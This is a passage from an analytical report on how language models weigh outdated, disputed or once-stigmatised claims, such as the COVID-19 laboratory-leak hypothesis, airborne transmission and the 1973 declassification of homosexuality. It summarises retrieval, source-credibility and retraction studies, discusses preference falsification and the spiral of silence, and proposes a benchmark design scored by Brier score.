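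Under the same instructions, an up-to-date document corrected between 97 and 100 per cent of the wrong answers to the 87 medical questions, and it never turned a right answer into a wrong one. So a newer document corrects the answer if the search finds it instead of the older version. The same should apply to the airborne spread of COVID-19. A page from March 2020 about droplets could overturn a correct answer, and WHO's later guidance could restore it.

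It applies less well to the laboratory hypothesis. Each "document" in the experiment was a single line with a year and a recommended action. It contained no evidence or argument, so the models could only follow it or not. An article about the pandemic's origin gives reasons, which might make a model less likely to follow it, or more likely if the reasons are persuasive.

### Dates alone and stated limits

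A current document and an outdated one recommend different things, so the poisoning rate can't show whether a model pays attention to time. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues therefore kept the old document the same and changed only the date for which the model had to answer. One date fell while the old advice still applied and the other after it had lapsed. From the answers they calculated the applicability gap:

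applicability gap = (share of old answers while the advice applies) − (share of old answers after it has lapsed).

A model that always gives the old answer before the change and never afterwards scores 1. One that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | Lapse date stated in a sentence | Lapse date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
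| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, one of the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in only six of the 50 cases and the other in only seven. Once the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, both switched in nearly all cases.

The low scores in the first column are less surprising given that a prompt with only dates doesn't contain the date of the change. The model has to remember it, and these models date from 2024. For the high scores, the researchers had already done the difficult part by finding out when the advice lapsed. With that date in the prompt, the model only had to compare two dates. Ahmed and colleagues traced the effect to particular components of the large models and found that the same components also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

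Recognizing outdated advice also wasn't enough to make the model give the current answer. In a separate prompt, the smaller Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it failed to give the current answer to 35 of the 53 questions it could otherwise answer.

A developer can instead try to keep old documents out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues re-ranked search results with the score

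0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says it replaces something,

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, this lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. With wrong dates, it never picked the current document, and most web pages lack a reliable date.

For a disputed claim, the rule could do harm even with perfect dates, because the score doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. In a collection that runs from 2020 to 2025, the 2022 studies of the Wuhan market would have a recency of 0.4, and the White House's 2025 page on the laboratory leak would have a recency of 1. The page would rank higher unless the studies' similarity scores were more than 0.6 above its own, a large margin for documents on the same subject.

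### Letting the model search

Many chatbots now decide when to search the web and what to open. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. They gave seven model configurations the same frozen list of ten results for each fact. Searching raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points.

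The remaining errors often came from answers based on snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows under each result. Across the seven configurations, answers were outdated 6.4 per cent of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3 per cent of the time when it opened a page and cited it. With its own search tool, GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6 per cent of the cases where it searched. In August 2026 it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after someone else had taken over, and cited an old article on the company's site.

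This is a correlation, but a further test supports the explanation. When Gemma-4-31B had to find the right page itself, it accepted the outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases about athletes' clubs, and it opened no page in any of those 14. When Walters and colleagues put the page in the prompt, it never accepted the outdated claim, though the smaller Qwen3-8B still did in 8 of 49 cases. In a related experiment, the prompt also asserted the old club. When Qwen3-8B failed there, the new club typically ranked higher in some of the earlier layers, but the old one overtook it near the end.

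Snippets could cause more trouble for once-stigmatized claims. When a recent article quotes the old dismissal only to criticize it, a snippet can easily include the quotation without the criticism. A model that read only the snippet would see the old dismissal with a recent date. Walters and colleagues didn't test this, because they used facts such as chief executives, drug labels and football transfers.

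Guan and colleagues found that searching helped much less on TempoMed-Bench's medical guideline questions. They connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, that can look up papers.

| Model and tool | Change on current guidelines | Change on historical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | −1.2 points | +3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | +1.1 points | +2.2 points |
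| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | +5.6 points | +14.1 points |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | −3.2 points | +5.9 points |

Even after its largest improvement, GPT-5 answered only about 52 per cent of the historical questions correctly. Guan and colleagues describe one case in which the tool found the right guideline, but a general web search added other documents and the model answered wrongly. They attribute the error to conflict among the documents. One case can't establish that as the main cause, though it fits the other findings. The two search studies differ mainly in what the model already knew. The facts in Walters and colleagues' study were all newer than the models, so almost any search would help, whereas GPT-5 already answered about 80 per cent of the current guideline questions without searching.

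### Supplying the revision itself

A prompt can also contain both the old recommendation and the new evidence, which leaves little doubt about what has changed. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ChronoEvo from 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation, its year and supporting passages from the newer guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included every clinically important part of the revision.

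| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 14 models but still left something out or got something wrong in more than a fifth of cases. Two physicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged that 92 per cent recognized the change and 52 per cent fully incorporated it, a somewhat larger gap than GPT-5 had found. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong.

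Most of the gap, however, comes from errors other than repeating old advice. Only 5.9 per cent of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content. More common faults included leaving out a condition and getting the strength of a recommendation wrong. When Zeng and colleagues told the model to put the new evidence first, outdated content fell to 4.3 per cent, but full incorporation rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent.

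Old content survived in 10.7 per cent of answers when the revision altered a recommendation's strength or certainty, compared with 3.0 per cent when it added something new. This difference is relevant to the laboratory hypothesis, because much of what changed in May 2021 was how firmly people felt able to reject it. A model could learn from the prompt that opinion had shifted and still carry over too much of the old certainty, or drop the qualification that most agencies hold their views with low confidence. Such errors can be checked against the correct final wording when a guideline is revised, but people disagree about how to word claims about the origin of COVID-19.

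### When the documents disagree

A search on a disputed subject usually returns documents that disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* examines how 13 open-weight models choose between them. Each prompt contained two tables that gave different values for one fact about an invented person, place or thing. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without an invented source's name on each table. All 13 models favoured information with a named source, and 11 preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

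Repetition could reverse that order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models favoured it over a government table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Identical tables from two different users caused a shift of about 34 points. A single table naming both users caused a shift of only about 6, although just as many people were vouching for the claim. The models were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

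Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Combining a prompt about credibility with fine-tuning a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. In that comparison the model kept about 73 per cent of its original preference for the government's version.

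In 2020, health agencies and newspapers agreed in dismissing a laboratory leak as the pandemic's origin, so a preference for government sources would have favoured that dismissal. The phrases repeated across those sources would have strengthened the effect. Since 2025, the same preference could favour a leak if the search returned the White House's page, even if the evidence hadn't changed. According to the paper's ethics statement, outside interests can capture institutions, and marginalized individuals are sometimes more credible than the official view. The experiments used equally plausible invented facts and forced the models to pick an answer, so a model that knows the subject and can explain itself may do better.

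### When a supporting document loses its standing

People also update a prompt by telling the model that an earlier source was wrong. The model should then drop the source and check whether the rest of the evidence still supports the conclusion. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this with ten open-weight models. In its simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and every model correctly chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement about priority.

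When one reason for choosing B no longer held but B also had the highest score, B was still the right choice, yet the models chose it only 46.7 per cent of the time. When another candidate had the highest score, they correctly switched 93.1 per cent of the time. They tended to drop a conclusion after losing one reason for it, even if another reason still supported it. Writing out a short chain of reasoning raised the rate of correctly staying with B to 74.5 per cent. Across four sets of tasks, an instruction to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average when the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on such cases helped much more, though mainly on tasks like the ones used in training.

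The dispute over the 2020 *Nature Medicine* paper could lead a model into the same error. Suppose the journal retracted the paper, and a user told a chatbot so and asked where the virus came from. The retraction would remove one argument for a natural origin but would not affect the 2022 studies of early cases and lineages. A model that behaved like those Park and colleagues tested might abandon the natural-origin explanation anyway. Similarly, if the user said that the report of sick staff at the Wuhan institute had proved uninformative, the model could wrongly dismiss a laboratory accident, even though the other arguments for one would be unaffected. These cases are harder than ranking three candidates because the remaining evidence is itself in dispute.

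### A stigma has no expiry date

The most effective remedy in these experiments was to state when the old advice stopped applying. This works for guidelines because an organization issues and later replaces them, but no organization issues a stigma or records when it ends.

An incomplete register can mislead a model even about official documents. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards. In 24 cases, the answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. Given only summaries of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete register that listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini caught 1, GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 17 to 9.

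Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, hardly helped. A warning that the register might be incomplete brought these three models back to 22, 23 and 17, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid. A system that relied on a list of lapsed statements would have a similar weakness with stigmatized claims. It would find no entry for "the laboratory hypothesis is a conspiracy theory", and the model might treat the missing entry as evidence that the statement still held.

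Someone could write an entry by hand, but would have to choose the date and the audience. 26 May 2021 is a reasonable choice for US politics and the press, but not for virologists, some of whom were still calling the laboratory-origin hypothesis a conspiracy theory in 2025. The entry would also differ from a guideline's lapse date, because a new recommendation replaces a lapsed guideline, while the end of the penalty for a claim lets people discuss it without making the opposing claim false. A model that treated the two alike might switch from confidently denying a laboratory origin to confidently asserting one.

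Airborne transmission looks more like a guideline, because WHO changed its public guidance on known dates in 2021. A prompt that included those dates would probably produce the right answer for today. But a model would also score well on the applicability gap by answering "not airborne" as of June 2020, since that was the official position, even though the choir outbreak had provided evidence against it three months earlier. Even in an ordinary evidence reversal, the official position can conflict with good evidence for a while, and stigma can prolong the conflict.

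Adding the newest documents doesn't settle the laboratory case either. WHO's advisory group and the White House are both official bodies and published their conflicting positions in the same year, so a model can't choose between them by recency or type of source. It would have to compare the evidence each cites.

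## How should a model weigh text written while a claim was stigmatized?

Counting the documents for and against a claim partly measures how willing people were to write them. Suppose 1,000 people know a subject well and 300 of them find a claim plausible. While the claim is stigmatized, 5 per cent of those 300 write a document about it, compared with 40 per cent of the other 700. That makes 15 documents in favour and 280 against, so about 5 per cent of the documents support a claim that 30 per cent of informed people find plausible. If the stigma then ends and everyone writes at the 40 per cent rate, there are 120 documents in favour and 280 against, so the share in favour rises to 30 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind.

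A model should not simply give more weight to claims that were once stigmatized, because a small share of supporting text can also mean that few people found the claim plausible. Suppose only about 50 of another 1,000 people find it plausible, and all of them write freely at the 40 per cent rate. They produce about 20 documents in favour and 380 against, which is again 5 per cent, so nobody can use the balance of the text to tell the two groups apart. The totals differ (295 documents against 400), but interpreting that difference requires knowing how many informed people there were and how often they would normally write, and nobody knows this for the web.

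In odds, the relation is

odds in the text = odds among informed people × *r*,

where *r* is the believers' rate of writing divided by everyone else's. In the first group this is 3/7 × 1/8, and in the second it is roughly 1/19 × 1. A corpus supplies the left-hand side, and the answer depends on what one assumes about *r*.

| Assumed *r* | Share of believers that would produce the same 5% of documents |
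|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 1/2 | 10% |
| 1/4 | 18% |
| 1/8 | 30% |
| 1/16 | 46% |

Someone who feels sure that the stigma was severe can therefore raise their estimate of a view's support from a fringe to nearly half of informed opinion without reading any new documents.

### What is known about silence

One source of the problem is what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*, defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including the participants. Citizens who despised their governments had hidden it from one another, so open opposition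 could grow explosively once enough of them lost their fear. His definition concerns preferences, but social pressure can also lead a scientist to misstate a belief about a virus. Some of the people who suddenly took the laboratory hypothesis seriously in public in May 2021 had probably done so in private all along.

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German opinion researcher, described the related spiral of silence in 1974. People who think most others around them disagree tend to stay quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes the view look rarer than it is, which silences more people. She allowed for a "hard core" who speak up anyway. While a claim is stigmatized, these people write much of what appears in its favour, and they aren't necessarily its most careful advocates. The few favourable documents may therefore be worse than what the believers who stayed silent would have written.

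Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, tried to measure the effect on Reddit. They surveyed members of twelve political communities, since existing posts would not show what people had decided not to post, and collected 439 responses. People who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1 per cent of the time and were about half as likely to post as people who believed they were in the majority. They were also less willing to post where moderation was stricter. Members were less likely to upvote minority opinions too, which matters for training sets that select web pages by Reddit votes.

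The same study compared the political leaning of links posted on r/politics, a huge community for US political news, with that of its active members. Of the links, 74.4 per cent leaned liberal, compared with 58.6 per cent of the members. The links again overstated the odds that a member leaned liberal by a factor of about two, although some of that difference may come from which members enjoy posting.

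An *r* of one half would raise the 5 per cent in the example to 10, well short of 30. One half may be too high for a claim that could get a scientist fired, because the survey deliberately covered only opinions that members thought acceptable to discuss. Still, it is a measured value, unlike the 1/8 invented for the example.

People also change what they say. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20, and found that those who did speak often adjusted their stated views towards what they thought was the group's norm. So some of the 280 documents against the claim could come from people who half believe it.

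### When agreement counts as evidence

A model asked where a virus came from is much like a layperson listening to experts. Its training data includes their arguments, but it can't inspect the market or the laboratory. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered the arguments they offer, how many other experts side with each, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policymakers a similar list.

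Goldman's warning about numbers is the part that bears most on training data. Suppose that expert X accepts a hypothesis H, and then Y accepts it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

If Y would repeat X's view whether or not it was true, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 in both cases, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. For example, a thousand disciples who repeat whatever their guru says add nothing to the guru's own testimony. Similarly, a hundred newspapers that took the phrase "debunked conspiracy theory" from the same few scientists aren't a hundred independent sources, even though they appear as a hundred documents in pretraining.

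In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that judging a claim by how many people believe it is often a bad idea, but he argues that the principle behind Goldman's warning isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One exception is a science reporter who could have called any of fifty virologists and is good at recognizing careful ones. Such a reporter gives readers some evidence by choosing whom to quote. A sensible model would therefore give copies a low weight, but not always zero.

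Pressure weakens even first-hand testimony, by an amount that depends on whether dissenters conform or fall silent. Suppose that, without pressure, a virologist would dismiss a laboratory origin with a probability of 80 per cent if the virus was natural and 20 per cent if it came from a laboratory. Each dismissal then multiplies the odds of a natural origin by 4. If pressure makes half of the dissenters endorse the dismissal, the probabilities rise to 90 and 60 per cent, and each dismissal multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

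If the same half say nothing instead, the probabilities of a dismissal stay at 80 and 20 percent, so a dismissal still favors a natural origin by a factor of 4. But readers then overlook the silent virologists, who would be four times as common if the virus came from a laboratory. In practice, silence is much harder to use as evidence, because most virologists who never wrote about the pandemic's origin were working on something else.

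### Four policies

A developer could tell a model to follow the current consensus, to weigh the evidence itself, to discount text written under pressure, or to report the disagreement and its history. The table applies each policy to the cases from the start of the report, at dates when the answer was not obvious or had recently changed.

| Question and date | Follow consensus | Weigh evidence | Discount pressured text | Report disagreement |
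|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is COVID-19 airborne? April 2020 | No | Quite possibly, at least indoors | Less sure that it isn't | WHO denies it; some aerosol researchers disagree |
| Should babies eat peanut? 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes; nothing to discount | Yes; older advice was the opposite |
| Do words about old age make people walk slowly? 2011 | Yes | Uncertain; the studies were small | Less sure that they do | Few published doubts to report |
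| Did COVID-19 start with a laboratory accident? April 2020 | No | Too little evidence to say | Too little evidence to say | Most published experts say no; nobody has investigated |
| The same question, December 2026 | Depends on whose consensus | Probably not, but a few numbers decide it | Less weight to opinions from 2020 and from 2025 | Most virologists say no; the White House says yes |

### Following the current consensus

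Most people use this policy for most subjects, and they are usually right to. Specialists have seen more evidence than outsiders and have argued over it with people who can catch their mistakes. Outsiders can also check whether a model is following the policy, which is much harder when the model does its own weighing. Today the policy gives good answers about peanuts, airborne spread and the walking study.

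Relying on accepted opinion gave bad answers about airborne spread in April 2020 and about the walking study in 2011, when official or textbook opinion was firm and the evidence wasn't. The laboratory hypothesis adds a further difficulty, because pressure can produce acceptance as well as rejection. If the penalty in the example of 1,000 people fell on disbelievers instead, 40 per cent of the 300 believers would write, but only 5 per cent of the other 700. They would produce 120 documents in favour and 35 against, so 77 per cent of the text would support a claim that 30 per cent of them believe. Endorsement by the White House has not removed virologists from the literature in this way, but a model that treated the latest official statement as the consensus would be responding to an election rather than to evidence about the virus.

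Models could also amplify a false consensus among themselves. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, had 100 agents with different invented personalities rate a film one after another, showing each the average of the earlier ratings. Opinions were mixed at first, but whichever side was slightly ahead tended to take over. Without the averages, the ratings stayed varied. The agents had nothing to fear and no private opinion to hide, so this is conformity rather than silence, and rating a film is very different from judging a factual claim. Still, the result suggests caution about inferring consensus from web pages, now that models write some of them.

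Defenders of the policy can reply that the problem is how consensus is measured. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, ran the survey behind the earlier statement that most scientists in the field favour an animal origin, and designed it so that even they couldn't link answers to names. The 168 participants from 47 countries, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent and a research accident 21 per cent. The median for a natural origin was 90 per cent, but one expert in five put the chance of some other origin at 50 per cent or more. Only 12 per cent thought the question needed no further research.

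This anonymous survey is about as close as anyone has come to measuring private opinion on a stigmatized factual claim. The responses support the virologists' public position on which origin is likelier but show much more doubt than the 2020 statements did, though the experts may have been more or less certain at that time. Only 15 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and the researchers excluded countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China. Anonymity also can't undo the effect of having read a lopsided literature. No such survey exists for most disputed claims, so a model can only estimate the consensus from what people published.

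### Weighing the evidence itself

The choir outbreak was evidence of airborne spread regardless of what WHO was willing to say. The LEAP trial results and the infrared sensor readings in the walking experiment were also evidence regardless of what people were willing to say about them. A model that reasoned from observations like these would depend much less on who was free to speak, and it could have recognized airborne spread a year before the official advice did.

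The origin of the virus is a harder case. In 2022 the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey told NPR that there was a "1 in 10,000" chance that the virus came from a laboratory and the first cluster of cases appeared at the market by coincidence. But Weissman argues that a market in Wuhan was an unlikely place for the virus to cross into people, because the city's share of China's wildlife trade is at least ten times smaller than its share of the population. He also points out that Chinese authorities reported no infection in more than 80,000 animal samples.

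Combining Weissman's odds with Worobey's figure shows how much the result depends on a single judgement. Weissman put the odds at about 11 to 1 in favour of a laboratory after considering the virus family and the city, but before allowing for uncertainty. If an outbreak of natural origin was certain to produce a cluster at the market, and Worobey's figure is the chance of seeing that cluster after a laboratory accident, then multiplying by it turns those odds into nearly 900 to 1 against a laboratory. A critic who suspects that doctors found cases near the market because they looked there might allow a factor of only 10, which would make the odds about even. No experiment would supply the right factor, so a precise probability from a model would mostly reflect its choice of assumption.

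Stigma also affects which evidence exists. A researcher who avoids a subject publishes no opinions about it and runs no studies of it. So weighing the evidence doesn't fully correct for stigma.

A supporter might say that this doesn't defeat the policy, since a model can show which numbers drive the result and decline to be more precise than those numbers justify. The results from other outsiders are somewhat encouraging. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) describes a survey of more than 50 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, who began discussing the question online in December 2023. As a group, they put natural origin at 74 per cent, close to the experts' 77. But the forecasters could read the experts, so by Goldman's reasoning their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a second, separate panel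 would be.

### Discounting text written under pressure

In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul released private messages among the scientists who wrote the 2020 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to his office's *Featured Files* (2026), Kristian Andersen put the odds of a laboratory leak at 30 per cent, and Eddie Holmes put them at 20 per cent and later at 10. The paper stated that no laboratory-based scenario was plausible. If the figures are right and date from about the same time as the paper, it expressed more confidence than its authors had, and a model should give that opinion less weight.

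That "if" is uncertain because Paul is a party to the dispute and his office's summary doesn't date either estimate. Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026) reports the rival reading of the records, in which scientists asked normal questions early on and became more confident as they learned more. In his later notes, Fauci describes being almost certain of a natural origin while keeping an open mind about a leak. A scientist who gives a leak a 30 per cent chance also still thinks it is the less likely explanation. Based on these messages, a discount should reduce the model's confidence in the 2020 verdict but not reverse the verdict.

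The most serious objection to discounting for pressure is that most disreputable claims are false. Suppose 5 per cent of them are true (nobody knows the real figure). With the numbers used for the virologists, one expert's dismissal lowers a claim's probability from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent if the expert spoke freely, and to 3.4 per cent if half of the would-be dissenters were conforming. Discounting for pressure more than doubles the probability, but the claim is still very unlikely. Ignoring the dismissal altogether would only return the probability to 5 per cent, because stigma can weaken the evidence against a claim but doesn't provide evidence for it.

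A model should base a claim's starting probability on what the claim says, not on what it is associated with. As Weissman recounts, the first SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, so people had good reason in 2020 to consider a laboratory origin for COVID-19 more plausible than a conspiracy theory such as the faked moon landing.

Discounting text written under stigma could also make a claim impossible to refute. Fringe movements often believe that thousands of experts secretly agree with them, and if silence counts as support, a claim's lack of supporters becomes evidence for it. A model can guard against this by requiring evidence of pressure other than the claim's unpopularity. Facebook's written ban would count, as would an anonymous survey whose results differed from what the same profession published, but a shortage of experts defending the claim would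 not. The test has to apply to pressure on either side, so the 2026 demand that *Nature Medicine* consider a retraction also counts.

Even when a model is right to discount text written while a claim was stigmatized, it should discount only the opinions in that text. The reliability of a map of early cases, for example, depends on how the cases were sampled, whatever its makers thought of the laboratory hypothesis.

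### Reporting the disagreement and its history

A reader who finds a newspaper article from 2020 and a White House page from 2025 will want to know why they contradict each other. The model can explain that with a short history of the debate, but not with a verdict on where the virus came from. This policy is also easier to follow, because the model can describe who believes what without first answering a question that several intelligence agencies have failed to settle.

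The policy can become a way of avoiding the question or, like even-handedness, give the weaker side of a factual claim too much weight. It also works worst during a stigma period, when it is most needed, because there is little open disagreement to report, as with the walking study in 2011.

The model can solve much of this problem by saying roughly how many informed people hold each view, and which people, and by leaving the history until after the answer. The amount of history should depend on whether it would change how the user reads other sources. For peanuts, a clause warning that older leaflets give the opposite advice is enough. Social priming needs a sentence or two to explain that the walking study failed to replicate but word priming has been replicated.

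### When a claim mixes facts and values

On 15 December 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from the association's list of mental disorders. Opponents forced a referendum of the members the next year, and 58 per cent of voters upheld the decision. Critics have cited that referendum ever since as proof that politics settled a scientific question.

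The sentence "homosexuality is a mental disorder" makes a factual claim and also relies on a definition of "disorder". The factual claim is that being gay in itself makes people unwell or unable to cope. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study comparing personality tests from 30 gay men and 30 straight men, none of them in therapy. Experts who read the results without knowing whose they were couldn't tell the groups apart. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the American Psychiatric Association's proposal to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder, supplied the definition. He proposed that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or impaired a person's ability to function socially. Many gay people met neither condition. The association's members could change the definition by voting, but not Hooker's results.

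Stigma had distorted the data here as well as the debate. Psychiatrists mostly knew gay people as patients who had sought help because they were unhappy. Gay people who were content, including some psychiatrists, had good reason to stay hidden. In 1972 John Fryer spoke to the association's annual meeting as a gay psychiatrist, wearing a mask and calling himself Dr. H. Anonymous. A psychiatrist in 1965 who generalized from patients made the same mistake as a model that generalizes from the 295 documents.

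Following the consensus on whether homosexuality is a mental disorder gives the right answer now but would have given the wrong one in 1970. Weighing the evidence addresses the factual part of the question but can't determine which definition of disorder to use. Automatically discounting a consensus when people hesitate to dissent from it would be a mistake here. In much of the world, people now hesitate to voice the old psychiatric view, so the discount would restore some credibility to that view. Hooker's findings and Spitzer's criterion don't depend on how many people feel free to object, so that hesitation is no reason to discount them.

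A model that separates the medical question from the moral one can say directly that homosexuality is not a mental disorder, give the criterion for a disorder and the findings, and describe the history if the user wants it. Whether same-sex relationships are morally right is a different question, which no personality test could answer, and a user who asks it should get a discussion of moral arguments. The model's medical answer shouldn't imply that these relationships are morally right or wrong.

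### An answer about the origin of COVID-19

Suppose a user asks in December 2026, with no further context, whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The following answer bases its conclusion on the evidence and checks that conclusion against anonymous expert opinion. It uses history only to explain the sources the user is likely to come across.

> Probably not, but nobody has established how the pandemic began. The public evidence favours natural transmission from animals to people but doesn't rule out a laboratory accident.

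The verdict comes first, and its two halves give different information. A model that wrote only "the origin remains unknown" would leave out which way the evidence leans. "Probably" is deliberately imprecise because a single assumption can change the odds substantially.

The earliest known cases of COVID-19 cluster around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, and researchers have found traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of the market. But no one has found an animal that carried the virus before the outbreak.

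These are observations, so the user can follow them up. The answer should mention the missing animal alongside the cluster, because it is the main gap in the case for a natural origin. Saving it for a list of the other side's arguments would make that case look more complete than it is.

> People suspect an accident because Wuhan has a leading centre for bat coronavirus research, and because scientists connected with it proposed in 2018 to build hybrid viruses. China has not released the laboratory records that could confirm or rule out an accident. There is no public evidence that any Wuhan laboratory had this virus before the pandemic.

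The answer presents the accident hypothesis as its better advocates would, then states what they lack. It says that the records are missing without treating their absence as proof of guilt.

In an anonymous survey published in 2024, 168 specialists gave a natural origin an average probability of 77 per cent and a research accident 21 per cent. In 2025, WHO's advisers also found that a natural origin was the best supported explanation. The White House says the virus came from a laboratory. US intelligence agencies are divided, and most have low confidence in their conclusions.

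The answer attributes each opinion to whoever holds it. It puts the survey ahead of the official bodies because the survey's participants risked nothing by answering, though a longer reply should mention the low response rate. It includes the White House's view because many users will have heard it, but gives it no extra weight for being official or recent.

The theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory had not been debunked in 2020, because nobody had been able to investigate it properly, but many articles from that year call it debunked. US intelligence agencies reject the separate claim that China built the virus as a weapon.

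The question needs no more history than this. Without the last sentence, a user who learns that one of the early dismissals was premature might conclude that both were. The answer deliberately omits Fauci's notes and the scientists' private messages because they provide very little evidence about where the virus came from. They would belong in an answer about whether scientists were candid in 2020.

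> Laboratory records from late 2019, or an infected animal from that time, could change this answer.

Readers can check later versions of the model against that standard. If a later version gave a different verdict and the only support for the change was a new government's web page, it would not meet the standard.

The same approach would have worked while the claim was stigmatized. In April 2020 a model could have said that most virologists who had written on the question expected a natural origin, that the genome showed no clear sign of engineering, and that nobody had yet published an investigation of a possible accident with a natural virus. Its developer would not have had to retract any of that in May 2021.

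## How can one test whether a model handles these claims well?

A good answer about the origin of COVID-19 might show only that a developer had prepared the model for that question. A proper test needs many claims and must separate the effect of evidence from the effect of acceptability. Researchers could ask finished models a balanced set of questions, test models whose training text ends at a past date, or train small models on invented text in which they decide what is true.

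### A balanced set of questions

The medical benchmarks cover claims whose evidence changed while their acceptability did not. A fuller set would cross the two kinds of change.

| | Acceptability changed | Acceptability stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence changed** | Airborne spread of COVID-19; the walking study in social priming | Peanuts in infancy |
| **Evidence stayed nearly the same** | Laboratory origin of COVID-19, from February 2020 to June 2021 | Smoking causes lung cancer; NASA faked the moon landings |

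Researchers can ask the model how well the evidence supported each claim at two dates, one before the change and one after. The model's probability should differ between the dates for claims in the top row and hardly change for those in the bottom row. If it jumps for the laboratory origin but not for smoking or the moon landings, the model's answers probably reflect what people were willing to write.

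The stable claims must include some that were disreputable throughout and are false. Otherwise a model could do well by siding with contrarians. In an invented set of 30 claims that all once carried a stigma, later evidence supported 10, and the other 20 are false. The table uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower is better.

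| Probability the model gives | 10 supported claims | 20 false claims | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to every claim | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 90% to every claim | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| One third to every claim | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 70% to supported claims, 10% to false ones | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If the test included only the ten supported claims, the contrarian in the second row would rank first. The third model beats both the contrarian and the conformist, although it uses only the proportion of supported and false claims in the set. Researchers should therefore also report the gap between the average probabilities a model gives to supported and false claims, which is zero for the first three models and 60 points for the last.

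Researchers should fix the rules for choosing claims before they see any model's answers, or they will pick the famous cases. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) give a useful example of such screening in *Time Machine Experiments*. They needed moral questions that both a modern model and one trained on text from before 1930 could answer. They started with about 420 poll questions and 44 from a second survey, then removed those that asked for facts or predictions or depended on later events. They also took words such as "wrong" out of the text. Screening left 41 questions, of which they used 12.

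For factual claims, the rules could require one document showing that a penalty existed and another showing when it began or ended. One panel would then judge the evidence for each claim without seeing who had endorsed the claim, and a second panel would judge the claim's acceptability without seeing the evidence. Claims on which the evidence panel disagreed would go into an unresolved group.

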